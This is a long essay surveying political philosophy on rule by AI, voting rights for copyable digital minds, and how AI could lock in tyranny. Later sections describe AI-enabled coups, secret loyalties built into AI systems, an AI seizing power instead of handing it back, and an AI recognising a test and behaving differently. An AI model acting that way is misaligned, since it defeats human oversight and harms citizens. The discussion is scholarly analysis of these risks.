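In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher built on Estlund's work to warn of a "threat of algocracy", or rule by algorithm. He was concerned about public bodies that already rely on algorithms to make decisions. If a decision is legitimate only when people can take part in it and understand the grounds for it, a government might lose legitimacy by adopting a more accurate system that nobody can follow. He doubted that people could solve the problem by resisting such systems or trying to keep up with them, at least without giving up other things they value.

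### What a perfect ruler would leave out

Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, imagines a more extreme algocracy. Its ruler, the "algocrat", has read everything in digital form and can correct for the biases in that material. It governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. It knows what citizens want, but decides for itself when their wishes should count.

People who defend democracy by its results, known as instrumentalists, would struggle to object to rule by an algocrat. They can point out that current AI systems are biased and can be hacked. But Lechterman argues that if engineers fixed these faults and the algocrat governed better, a consistent instrumentalist would have to regard handing over power as a moral obligation.

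Egalitarians instead defend democracy by arguing that giving some people more power than others treats them as wiser or worthier, and so creates a social hierarchy. Lechterman doubts that this argument works against the algocrat either. Nobody would question its intellectual superiority, and since it would not live among us as a member of society, it would not demand social privileges as a dictator does. An egalitarian could reply that somebody may own the algocrat. If a company trained it and could retrain it, the company's directors would stand above everyone else.

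Pettit's objection doesn't depend on social privileges, so it would apply even to an algocrat that nobody owned. If the algocrat is just a mechanism, like a thermostat, it is odd to trust it with questions of justice. If it makes its own judgements about justice, people live under the will of an agent they can't control.

Lechterman suggests that democracy still offers protection from alienation. Citizens of a democracy can see their laws as partly their own work. Under the algocrat, they would live in a world that someone else had made for them, even if every law was just. He leaves open how much this matters and accepts that many people might give up this protection in exchange for much less injustice.

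Alienation does seem to matter somewhat, as many adults find when they move back into their parents' well-run house. But one voter among fifty million already has very little influence over the laws. It would also be hard to defend democracy to parents whose child had died of a preventable disease by saying that it spared them from alienation. Alienation is therefore a reason to keep human government if it is nearly as good as the algocrat's, but a weak reason if it is far worse.

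Some proposals would give AI a large role in politics while still tying laws to citizens' wishes. The physicist César Hidalgo suggests giving each citizen a personal bot that learns their opinions and negotiates laws with everyone else's bots. The writer Jamie Susskind describes a "data democracy", in which a government infers what people want from data on their travel, purchases, searches and even metabolic rates. Lechterman objects that online behaviour may reveal people's vices better than their values, and that both proposals neglect the public debate in which people test and revise their opinions. Data democracy would probably do little to reduce alienation either, because people whose purchases had helped to set policy would hardly feel that they had made the law.

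### The machine that stops only grave wrongs

Persson and Savulescu's God Machine is a milder kind of superior ruler, because it leaves most of politics to humans. It is an imaginary computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. If someone is about to decide to murder, torture or rape, the machine makes him change his mind or forget the idea. It ignores petty theft and tax evasion, because Persson and Savulescu regard interference as bad in itself and think only a greater harm can justify it.

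John Harris objects that people need the "freedom to fall". In *Paradise Lost*, Milton's God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that even God could not have made falling impossible and left us free. He adds, "There is no virtue in doing what you must." *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that Harris values this freedom both as a part of autonomy and as a condition of virtue.

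Persson and Savulescu have a good argument that people can still be virtuous under the machine. If a man considers killing his business partner but decides against it out of decency, the machine is ready to intervene but doesn't need to. He deserves as much credit as a man with no machine watching, because he acted for the same reasons. They compare him to someone who stays in a room because she wants to, without knowing that the door is locked.

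Persson and Savulescu (2016) concede more about autonomy in *Enharrisment*, where they accept that the machine undermines freedom. It also restricts people more than the law does, since people can break a law and take the punishment, but nobody could commit these acts while the machine was running. Still, they think this loss is tiny compared with the harm to victims. The United Nations estimated that about 458,000 people died by homicide in 2021, and each of them lost all their freedom. If we count the victims' freedom as well, the machine might protect more choices than it removed.

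Sparrow argues that this underestimates the machine's power. A machine that could remove murderous intentions could remove any other intention too, so its subjects would be like the slave with the kind master. In his view, the machine would take away all of their freedom, not just their freedom to fall.

Harris asks how anyone could review or challenge such a machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review which acts it prevents. But the machine would always prevent some acts, such as killing innocent people, and if the assembly's members were about to permit such acts, it would change their minds too. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit on the assembly's power by pointing out that democracies make terrible mistakes.

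Some real constitutions also have permanent limits. Germany's has protected human dignity from amendment since 1949. But a German politician who opposes that clause can say so and campaign against it, even if the campaign fails, whereas a member of the God Machine's assembly would find that she no longer wanted to change the rule.

The machine's secrecy makes this worse. Suppose it mistakes a surgeon's plan to amputate a leg for a plan to torture. It makes the surgeon forget the operation and the patient dies, but neither the surgeon nor the assembly knows that the machine was responsible. People can't contest interference they never find out about. A machine that froze an attacker's arm and sent a record to a court might save nearly as many victims. It would leave people much freer, as long as they could discover its mistakes and change its rules.

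### Rulers with no human subjects

These objections apply differently if no humans are left. Bales distinguishes domination from "incapacitation", the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, and from "disenfranchisement", the loss of humanity's influence over how civilisation develops. Humans kept as well-treated pets would be dominated and disenfranchised, but perhaps not incapacitated. Extinction would disenfranchise humanity completely, but also end any domination of humans. If the last humans had died peacefully after choosing not to have children, Sparrow's argument about pets would no longer apply to the remaining AI systems. Lechterman's point about alienation would not apply either, unless some of those systems felt shut out of decisions themselves.

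If post-humans ruled only one another, whether the objections applied would depend on how they divided power. Pettit's conditions apply to agents of any species. A thousand post-humans of similar strength who could challenge their laws and remove their officials would be as free as citizens of a good human republic, even if any one of them could easily dominate a human. They could also see their laws as their own work.

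Under Raz's test, their government would have less authority based on expertise, because members who all judged well would gain little by deferring to an official. They would still gain by obeying rules that coordinate their actions. Estlund's requirement would remain hard to meet, because even Kavka's angels could disagree sincerely about whether switching off a digital mind is murder.

Greater intelligence would not protect a post-human from being dominated by another. Whoever owns a computer can pause or erase the minds that run on it, unless some law or rival prevents this. A digital mind far more intelligent than any human might therefore have as much reason to fear and flatter its owner as Pettit's slave or the tenant had.

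## Can political equality survive unequal and copyable minds?

Human republics limit domination partly by giving every adult the same legal rights and one vote. This works fairly well because adults differ in ability only within a narrow range, and because raising a new voter takes about eighteen years. Post-humans might differ from humans far more than any two people differ from each other, and a digital mind might be able to create another fully educated adult as quickly as copying a file.

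### Do equal rights depend on a shared human nature?

In 2004 *Foreign Policy* asked eight policy intellectuals which idea would most threaten humanity's welfare if people embraced it. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism, as Bostrom (2004) recounts in his reply, *Transhumanism*. Fukuyama's own essay, also titled *Transhumanism*, warned that the first victim might be equality. The American Declaration of Independence says that all men are created equal, but in 1776 that left out women and black people. Advanced societies slowly came to accept that being human is enough to entitle a person to political and legal equality. Fukuyama thinks this acceptance rests on a belief that all people share a human essence, beside which differences in skin colour, beauty and even intelligence hardly matter. If some people altered that essence, they might claim more rights than the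 people they left behind.

A reply in Reason questions whether people could lose their humanity so easily. If engineers found a gene for suicidal depression and suppressed it, later generations would still be human, just as happy people today are no less human than the poet Sylvia Plath. Removing many such traits might eventually produce something else, but it is hard to say which removal would make the difference. Fukuyama's historical argument is stronger. British campaigners against the slave trade used the motto "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" Humans who wanted equal treatment from post-humans couldn't appeal to shared humanity in this way, whether or not a human essence exists.

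The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried more about who does the altering. In a 2001 book, he argued that people can regard each other as free and equal only if nobody has designed anybody else. A daughter whose parents push her towards the piano can argue with them and give it up when she is older. If they chose her genes to make her musical, she can't respond in the same way, because the choice is already part of her body and she can never make a similar choice for them. Habermas accepted genetic changes that prevent severe disease, since parents can presume the child would consent.

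This is a weak objection to genetic design that leaves a person's options open. The daughter still decides whether to play, and her parents have no legal power over her once she is an adult. The objection is stronger against designing digital minds. A company might specify a worker's loyalties in detail and keep the ability to edit them. The worker's vote would count as much as a director's, but the worker would always vote as the directors wished.

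Equality could also rest on capacities rather than species or origin. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the American philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that people have equal moral status because each has enough of the capacities that make someone a person, such as the capacity to respond to moral reasons. Everyone above the threshold has the same status, however far above it they are. Rawls, who held a similar view, compared this to the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre. On this view, a post-human would have no more human rights than a bus driver, just as a Nobel laureate has no more than a bus driver now.

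Buchanan's critics ask why there should be only one threshold of moral status. Many people think that persons have a higher status than mice because persons can reason as well as feel, so a being with some further capacity might have a higher status than persons. Buchanan can't see what that status would be. Agar replies that we shouldn't expect to, because creatures below a threshold can't adequately describe what lies above it. That may be true, but then humans couldn't check a post-human's claim to a higher status, and anyone who wanted to dominate us could make the same claim falsely.

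The Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas also finds Buchanan's reply unconvincing. Most of us would turn a runaway tram away from a person and towards a mouse. If beings of higher status existed, it might likewise be permissible to turn the tram away from one of them and towards a human. Douglas answers that this need not make the overall distribution of protection against harm any worse, since the enhanced beings might gain protection as humans lost it, though that would not help the humans. But priority in an emergency is different from political power, since rescuers often save children first without anyone concluding that children should govern.

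A more practical threat to equality comes from the way societies judge competence. Most countries let adults sign contracts and manage their own money, but allow a court to appoint a guardian for those who can't. The American bioethicist Daniel Wikler asked whether much cleverer people could treat the rest of us as we treat the incompetent. A person counts as competent if she can handle the tasks her society sets, so a society can make her incompetent by setting harder ones. Suppose a typical mortgage were ten thousand pages long because post-humans could read it at a glance. Humans who signed one would often lose their homes, and post-humans might sincerely conclude that humans need guardians, even though humans' abilities and moral status hadn't changed. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* counts such paternalism among the dangers of radical enhancement, along with excluding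 ordinary people from cooperation and using them in research as people now use animals.

Buchanan's threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that humans would keep making their own decisions. Post-humans could keep some contracts short, or give humans advisers to explain the long ones, much as towns build ramps for people in wheelchairs. Human societies have moved in this direction. The UN's 2006 convention on disability requires states to help disabled people exercise their legal capacity. In 2019 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a rule that kept people from voting in federal elections if they had a court-appointed custodian for all their affairs. But such help would slow post-humans down, and humans would have to persuade them to accept the delay. Having a vote would make that easier, provided that human votes could still affect election results.

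### When voters can make more voters

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains why equal votes might not protect humans for long. Digital minds that copied themselves freely would soon become an enormous majority, and ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to control taxes, benefits and property law.

Suppose a state of ten million voters admits one digital mind as a citizen, and it begins copying itself. The mind and its copies double in number every week, so after *n* weeks there are 2^*n* of them, each with a vote.

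| Week | Copies | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.01% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.7% |
| 19 | 524,288 | 5% |
| 22 | 4,194,304 | 30% |
| 23 | 8,388,608 | 46% |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 63% |

If a parliament ignored the copies until they were as numerous as a minor party's supporters, it would have five weeks left to act. A larger electorate would help very little, since even in a state with a billion voters the copies would have a majority after 30 weeks.

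The copies would only need to exist on polling day. If a copy costs $5,000 a year to run, as in the earlier example of the uploaded lawyer, running it for one day costs about $14, so anyone with about $137 million could outvote ten million people. A rule that voters must have existed for eighteen years would prevent this, but it would also deny a vote to copies with an adult's memories and judgement, and copies kept running for eighteen years could still vote.

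Actual growth would probably be slower, because millions of minds need many computers. Copies might also come to disagree as their experiences diverged, but someone who wanted to win an election would copy the most reliable supporters available. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the making of minds.

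### What each remedy gives up

A state could make all the copies of a mind share one vote. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if humans could duplicate themselves at will, we would probably change our constitutions so that nobody could win an election by paying for "voting-clones", and that similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds. But copies that begin alike may live apart for decades. One might become a nurse and another a miner, each with as much to lose from a bad law as anyone else, yet each might have only a millionth of a vote because their creator chose to make a million copies. The rule is also easy to avoid, because a company could separately train a million minds to hold the same opinions without any of them being a copy of another.

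A milder version could follow the British scientist Lionel Penrose, who argued in 1946 that countries in a world assembly should have votes in proportion to the square root of their populations. The 16.8 million copies in week 24 would then have 4,096 votes between them. But if they kept doubling, they would still reach a majority by week 47.

A constitution could instead give humans and digital minds fixed blocs of votes, such as half each. Lebanon shows how this can go wrong. From 1943, its Christians and Muslims held parliamentary seats in a ratio of six to five, based on a 1932 census. The Muslim population grew faster but the ratio stayed the same, and resentment of it contributed to the civil war that began in 1975. With digital minds, a ratio could be out of date within weeks. The constitution would also have to say which bloc an uploaded human belonged to.

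By week 30 of the example there are about 1.07 billion copies, and the voting rules give very different results:

| Rule | Share of votes held by the ten million humans | Weight of a copy's vote, if a human's is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 0.9% | 1 |
| Half the votes for each bloc | 50% | about 1/107 |
| Square root of the number of copies | 99.7% | about 1/33,000 |
| One vote shared by all copies | almost 100% | about one billionth |

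Separate chambers would avoid the need to weigh votes. Humans would elect one house and digital minds another, and a law would need the approval of both. Neither group could then impose a law on the other, however large it became. But each could also block reform, so if digital minds began as property, humans could keep them that way. The two houses would also find it hard to debate each other. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. To a mind running at a thousand times human speed, the six months a human house might spend on a bill would feel like 500 years.

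Limits on copying would keep every vote equal. A state could require a permit for each new mind, or a bond large enough to pay for its needs. If people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, as Shulman and Bostrom imagine, governments would surely restrict its use. Limits on copying digital minds would take away some reproductive freedom and, like a singleton's controls, a good deal of privacy. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital inspectors with published code could search private computers, report any crime and then discard their memories of the inspection.

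They also suggest limiting the political power of illegal copies, so that people have less reason to make them. That would punish the copies for something their maker did. Whoever issued the permits could also choose the future electorate by licensing only minds that agreed with the government.

Shulman and Bostrom also discuss changing the voters instead of the rules, by creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the rights of humans. In a world made vastly richer by digital minds, humans might do very well with 0.01 per cent of the resources, and the majority could protect them as societies now protect the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that engineering minds to consent may be wrong. Habermas's objection applies here too, because humans would owe their safety to voters they had designed to provide it.

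### Could an AI without feelings be a citizen?

A state needs rules for counting digital voters only if some digital minds deserve a say. Most writers on the moral status of AI think it depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue in *Artificial Persons* (2026) that an AI could be a full member of the political community without being sentient.

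The argument starts from Rawls's later work, in which someone counts as a full and equal member of society if she has two "moral powers". The first is the capacity for a sense of justice, which means understanding fair terms of cooperation and acting from them. Without it, she couldn't keep to those terms. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, a view of what makes one's own life go well. If she had no aims of her own, she would gain nothing from fair terms.

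One objection is that a machine without feelings could only behave as if it cared about justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that Rawls wanted citizens to be sincere because insincere ones obey only while it suits them, and defect when the balance of power changes. A commitment that would survive such a change therefore meets his concern, and training might give an AI one without giving it feelings. Experimenters could test this by putting an AI in a simulated democracy, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority. They can't readily do this with a human. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar admit that a sophisticated AI might recognise the test and behave differently in real life.

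Another objection is that nothing can go well or badly for a being that feels nothing. One reply is that this depends on a disputed theory of welfare, and that Rawls wanted political principles that people could accept whatever their philosophy. An artist may care only about her work and not about her own happiness, yet she still has a conception of a good life. An AI could similarly aim to learn as much as it can or to help the needy. But the artist can suffer even if she doesn't care about suffering, so her case doesn't show that a being with no feelings would have anything at stake.

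They also reject the idea that political standing should rise with the degree of sentience. That would create castes and put humans with unusually faint feelings in a lower one. Testing people's inner lives before letting them vote would also be insulting, even if nearly everyone passed. Like Buchanan, they think everyone with enough of the relevant capacities is an equal.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think any current AI system qualifies. Today's models can discuss the major theories of justice at a high level but don't act on them consistently, and developers would probably have to build the two moral powers deliberately. If they did, people could add a sentience requirement to Rawls's account, reject the account, give artificial persons the same rights as humans, or rethink what such different persons owe each other. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively prefer the last option, partly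 because they doubt there is any clear answer to how many persons an AI contains if it can split into many copies and merge them again. They don't propose a way to count such an AI's votes, and they leave open whether humans and artificial persons should share a constitution or deal with each other as separate peoples.

Copying also makes their theory risky to apply. If every system that reliably shows the two moral powers is a citizen, anyone who can mass-produce such systems can create citizens in bulk. And if sentience matters after all, giving votes to machines that feel nothing would take power from beings who can suffer.

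Legal personality is a more modest status than citizenship. Companies have it but generally can't vote, so an AI could have it without becoming a voter. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, points out that legal systems already treat companies and some Indian temples as persons and could do the same for AI systems, but he argues that none should at present. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could say that the car should pay for any harm it caused, although the car might own nothing. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, a dozen American states have considered bills since 2022 that would deny legal personhood to AI in advance.

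### Too few rights, or too many

Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a society could make a terrible mistake by giving digital minds too few rights or too many. If people keep treating them as ordinary software, switching them off might amount to death on an enormous scale. If digital minds get full rights, including votes, they might soon outnumber humans and control most of how society is run. On moral views that give special importance to human values, that could mean losing almost everything worthwhile. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect self-interest to distort the decision. People who profit from digital minds might train their AI advisers with a bias and come to believe that these minds are mere tools.

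A state could try to avoid both mistakes by giving digital minds legal protection but no vote, which is roughly the position of children and foreign residents. A law against deleting or editing a mind without its consent would prevent some of the worst abuses without giving anyone a majority. One commenter in *ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, a LessWrong discussion of voting among copied minds, doubts that equal votes matter much, since he has no power over Google and doesn't find this inconvenient. But he can stop using Google, whereas a digital mind might have no way to leave the state that controls its hardware.

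Children gain the vote when they grow up, and many foreign residents can go home or become citizens. Digital minds who could never vote would depend on voters' goodwill, as farmed hens do, and voters who lived off the minds' labour would have a reason to neglect them. Protection without votes is therefore easier to defend as a temporary arrangement, while the state works out how to count copies, than as a permanent one. But the arrangement might last, because the voters who would have to end it would benefit from keeping it.

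### A society without humans

A society of only post-humans would have no human minority to protect, but its members might be even more unequal than those of a mixed society. Shulman and Bostrom describe possible minds ranging from insect-like ones to superintelligences that do more computing than all human brains combined. Wikler's problem could then recur at many levels of ability. A mind far more capable than any human might still be unable to cope with contracts written by and for even more capable minds.

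Copying would also be harder to control, because everyone could do it. Suppose ten post-humans have equal numbers of copies, so each group has 10 per cent of the votes. If only one group doubles, its share rises to 18 per cent. If all ten double, each still has 10 per cent but needs twice as many computers. Whatever the others do, each group gains votes by growing, although all of them would be better off if none did.

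The voting rule could affect how many minds there are. If each mind had one vote, minds would gain votes by splitting and lose them by merging. Giving votes in proportion to computing power would remove this incentive, but it would give control to whoever owned the most hardware. One large mind might also contain smaller ones. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an AI could create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them there, so the law might have to regulate private thoughts to protect those beings, which human states have never had to do.

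*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that Bostrom and Shulman seem to be adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which its basic concepts won't survive. The objection may be right about counting persons, since minds that split and merge have no fixed number. But any mind with aims of its own would still have reason to want protection from stronger ones, even if no one could say how many minds there were.

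Post-humans might be better able than humans to solve the problem, if they can make binding promises that others can check. While the ten groups were about equally strong, they could agree to stop copying themselves for votes. A group already much stronger than the other nine combined would have little reason to agree, and the others might get only as much say as it chose to give them.

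## In which kind of future is bad government easier to end?

Most of the worst governments in history could not be voted out, but they ended anyway. Spain became a democracy within three years of General Franco's death in 1975. Charles I ruled England without a parliament for eleven years, until he needed money for a war against the Scots and had to call one. Portuguese officers overthrew their country's dictatorship in 1974, Polish strikers helped end communist rule in the 1980s, and Vietnam invaded Cambodia and drove out the Khmer Rouge in 1979. Opinions also shift as younger people replace older ones. Swiss men voted two to one against women's suffrage in 1959, and about two to one in favour in 1971.

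Bad governments have ended because rulers die and their heirs quarrel or change course, because soldiers, workers and taxpayers stop cooperating, because rivals exist abroad, and because children think somewhat differently from their parents. Digital minds and AI workers could weaken all of these causes.

### Rulers who never die

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan argues that succession was the main weakness of the twentieth century's totalitarian regimes. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and only military defeat removed him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors then relaxed the system. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives. Caplan denies that economic failure forced these changes, because Communist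 rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. In his view, the new leaders were less willing to sacrifice lives and wealth.

A digital ruler would not need a successor. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely. He could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and nobody inside the regime would have wanted to reform it.

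A government of Stalins might be less stable than this suggests. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) points out that copies of a selfish person can still fall out with each other. The real Stalin killed many colleagues, and every copy would remember doing it. Finnveden and his co-authors expect newly designed AI systems to be more dependable, because their makers could leave out the desire for status or survival.

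It is also unclear how much ageing has shortened bad governments in general. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. Presumably most dictators lose power for some other reason before old age ends their rule. But ageing is a more important limit on rulers who have already dealt with the other threats, as Stalin and Mao had.

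An undying ruler might still change its mind. Finnveden and colleagues describe how an institution could prevent this using artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The institution would store a mind that understood the founding goals well enough to apply them to situations the founders never imagined. It would keep copies in many places, so that no local accident could destroy them all, and use error correction to fix small faults. For example, if each copy of a piece of data has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in a hundred million.

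Learning is harder to guard against than faulty hardware, because a system that learns about the world may come to understand its goals differently. The institution could restart the stored mind for each difficult case, give several copies the arguments in different orders, and follow the majority. It could also regularly reset its working systems to an earlier state and have systems with less exposure to new ideas check the others. If a question kept producing disagreement, the institution could stop everyone from thinking about it. In the extreme case, it would halt philosophy and technology altogether. Such a government could not discover its own mistakes, and its rulers might prefer it that way.

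These methods could make a tyranny permanent without making change impossible. Finnveden and colleagues say a feature of the future becomes locked in when people go from real uncertainty about how it will turn out to a much smaller range of likely outcomes. They avoid the more common definition, "almost impossible to change", because it depends on whose options we count. An undying ruler, for example, might be able to change its laws but never want to.

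They claim only that very long-lasting institutions are feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one. They also admit that they can't rule out every way an AI's goals might drift. They are most confident about a stagnant civilisation on Earth, which they think could last for millions of years.

### Soldiers and workers who don't refuse

In 1991, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament. A ruler with AI soldiers would not have to worry about such a refusal. AI workers would strike only if someone had built them to, and a government that owned them would not need to tax anyone.

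Loyal AI could also watch everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues consider what it would cost to assign a separate AI of human ability to each person. In 2022, computers that probably matched the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $87,600 a year. Watching eight billion people would therefore cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. At those rates, it would fall a thousandfold in about 12 to 39 years, and watching everyone would then cost less than 1 per cent of the world's present output.

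Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last much longer, since the Soviet government after Stalin kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main danger to such a regime is a high official who has secretly stopped believing in it, so Caplan worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep sceptics out of office. Digital officials might be easier to screen than human ones. Inspectors who knew how to read their minds could find the doubters and replace them with copies saved before the doubts began.

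A ruler who designed its subjects to support it might not need to watch them, and MacAskill thinks a future dictatorship would probably work this way. The same technique could stop opinions from changing even where there was no dictator. The physicist Max Planck thought new scientific ideas win mainly because the old scientists die, and MacAskill suggests moral progress might work similarly. Swiss men voted against women's suffrage in 1959, and if they could have chosen their sons' opinions, women might have waited much longer for the vote.

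### A world with nowhere to compare

Foreign countries can end a bad government without invading. Caplan thinks communist leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. The party's elite saw this most clearly because they travelled the most. A regime can keep its officials from making such comparisons by closing its borders, as Albania did, but it then misses new ideas from abroad and falls behind its rivals. Those rivals may eventually become strong enough to remove it at little risk to themselves.

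A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no evidence that a better way of life was possible, and its economy could stagnate without anyone overtaking it. A few totalitarian states that shared the world between them would be nearly as secure, as long as they all stagnated.

For this reason, Caplan thinks world government is the most dangerous political development. He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. The chance would be 25 per cent if the number of countries fell to one, and 0.1 per cent if the number did not fall. He admits that these estimates involve a lot of guesswork. But the proposals for a singleton to restrain ruthless competitors would create the condition he thinks is most dangerous.

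Keeping many separate states would help less if attack became much harder than defence. MacAskill points out that whoever first settled a star system might then be able to hold it indefinitely. A free society that grew slowly would need this defensive advantage to survive beside faster-growing rivals, but it would also protect a tyranny from liberators. The tyranny's officials could still see free societies through telescopes and might be influenced by their example, unless the officials had been designed to be indifferent to it.

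Rulers have also brought themselves down through bad judgement, as Hitler did by declaring war on the United States. MacAskill expects advanced AI to make such mistakes rarer, because leaders will have much better forecasts. Those forecasts would not help a ruler who refused to hear bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and a dictator who trained his AI advisers to please him might end up no better informed.

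### How long could a regime last?

Small changes in a regime's yearly risk of overthrow greatly affect its chance of surviving for a long time. If a regime has the same chance *p* of falling each year, its chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. Its half-life, the time by which it has a 50% chance of having fallen, is ln 2 / −ln(1 − *p*).

| Yearly chance of overthrow | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
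|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | about 1 in 600 million |
| 0.1% | about 690 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 years | 99% | 90% |

To reach the bottom row, a regime would have to remove nearly every threat. Suppose its 2 per cent yearly risk consists of 0.7 points from succession, 0.5 from disobedient soldiers, 0.4 from foreign rivals, 0.2 from strikes and tax revolts, and 0.2 from changing ideas. If undying rulers and AI soldiers, workers and citizens removed everything except the foreign rivals, the risk would fall to 0.4 per cent. The half-life would rise to about 173 years, which is five times as long as before but far short of 6,900. One independent threat that the rulers can't remove is therefore enough to keep a bad government from lasting for thousands of years.

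But the risk might not stay constant. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government uses each period in power to make itself secure for a longer one. Suppose a regime has a 20 per cent chance of falling in its first ten years, a 10 per cent chance in the next twenty and a 5 per cent chance in the forty after that, and each later period is also twice as long and half as risky as the one before. Its chance of never falling is then about 65 per cent, whereas a regime with a constant risk, however small, is certain to fall eventually. The rulers in MacAskill's example don't need the technology for permanent rule when they seize power, as long as they can hold on until someone develops it.

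Some writers who take this danger seriously still doubt that anyone could achieve it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that a regime would have to dominate a substantial part of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that are stable for billions of years. But in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he called lock-in one of the weakest points in his case, and his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". No past society had these tools, so nobody can check the estimates against history.

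### Coups by humans with loyal machines

Nothing in the table depends on whether the rulers are human. A human dictator with an AI army would be about as hard to overthrow as a digital one with the same army. He would still grow old unless he found a cure for ageing, but he might leave his power to an AI that knew exactly what he wanted.

Such a dictator might not need a large movement behind him. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a small group, or even one person, might take over a country with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies or projects building the most advanced AI, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

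They name three dangers. An institution's leaders could make its AI workforce loyal only to themselves. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that other people use and trust, so an army might buy a million robots without knowing whom they would ultimately obey. And a few people might have sole access to the most capable systems, leaving nobody else able to resist.

*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants. The number of these people matters as well as their character. Suppose that a plot needs 500 officers, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is only 0.7 per cent. If the plotters instead use 500 copies of one AI that has the same 1 per cent chance of exposing the plot, and all the copies respond alike, the chance that none exposes it is 99 per cent.

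Copying could also work against the plotters. If developers had trained the AI to be 95 per cent likely to refuse to help with a coup, the 500 copies would be a better safeguard than most armies. People outside the company would need a way to check the training, because otherwise they would be trusting the people best placed to corrupt it.

A reader who discussed *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong argued that human coups and AI takeovers are not really separate dangers, because an attempted human coup could make an AI takeover much easier. Someone who tells an AI to seize a country has to trust it to hand over power afterwards, and can't easily use other humans to control it in the meantime. If so, the person attempting the coup may already have lost control of the outcome by the time anyone asks whether a human or an AI usurper would be worse.

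### States that no longer need their people

A government could also stop serving its people without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve their citizens partly because citizens can vote and protest, and partly because states need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. That need forces states to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Even an autocrat has to treat the police well enough that they don't join a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may do more than elections to make governments serve their citizens, and that people overlook it because every state so far has had it.

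AI could gradually remove a government's need for its citizens. If machines did most of the work, the government would get most of its revenue from the companies that owned them and would have less reason to pay for schools. If machines made up the police and army, the forces sent to control protests would have no relatives among the protesters. If machines drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might no longer understand them well enough to object. These changes could each look like an improvement at the time, with less crime and corruption and better public services, and competition between countries would make them hard to refuse.

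The nearest existing cases are "rentier states", whose income comes largely from oil or other resources. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. By contrast, they think South Korea and Taiwan became democracies partly because their autocratic rulers needed to educate the population.

Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries more authoritarian. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals generally did not. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the money into a public fund. This suggests that citizens can keep control of a government that no longer relies on their taxes if they have strong institutions before the money arrives.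 But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army.

Pensioners also fit the theory poorly. They do little paid work and can't fight, yet many democracies treat them generously, because they vote in large numbers and younger people expect to grow old. Votes can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. That protection might weaken if officials relied on AI to decide what was possible and companies used AI to shape what voters wanted. Kulveit and colleagues expect these pressures to reinforce each other, with wealth buying influence over laws and public opinion, and that influence producing more wealth.

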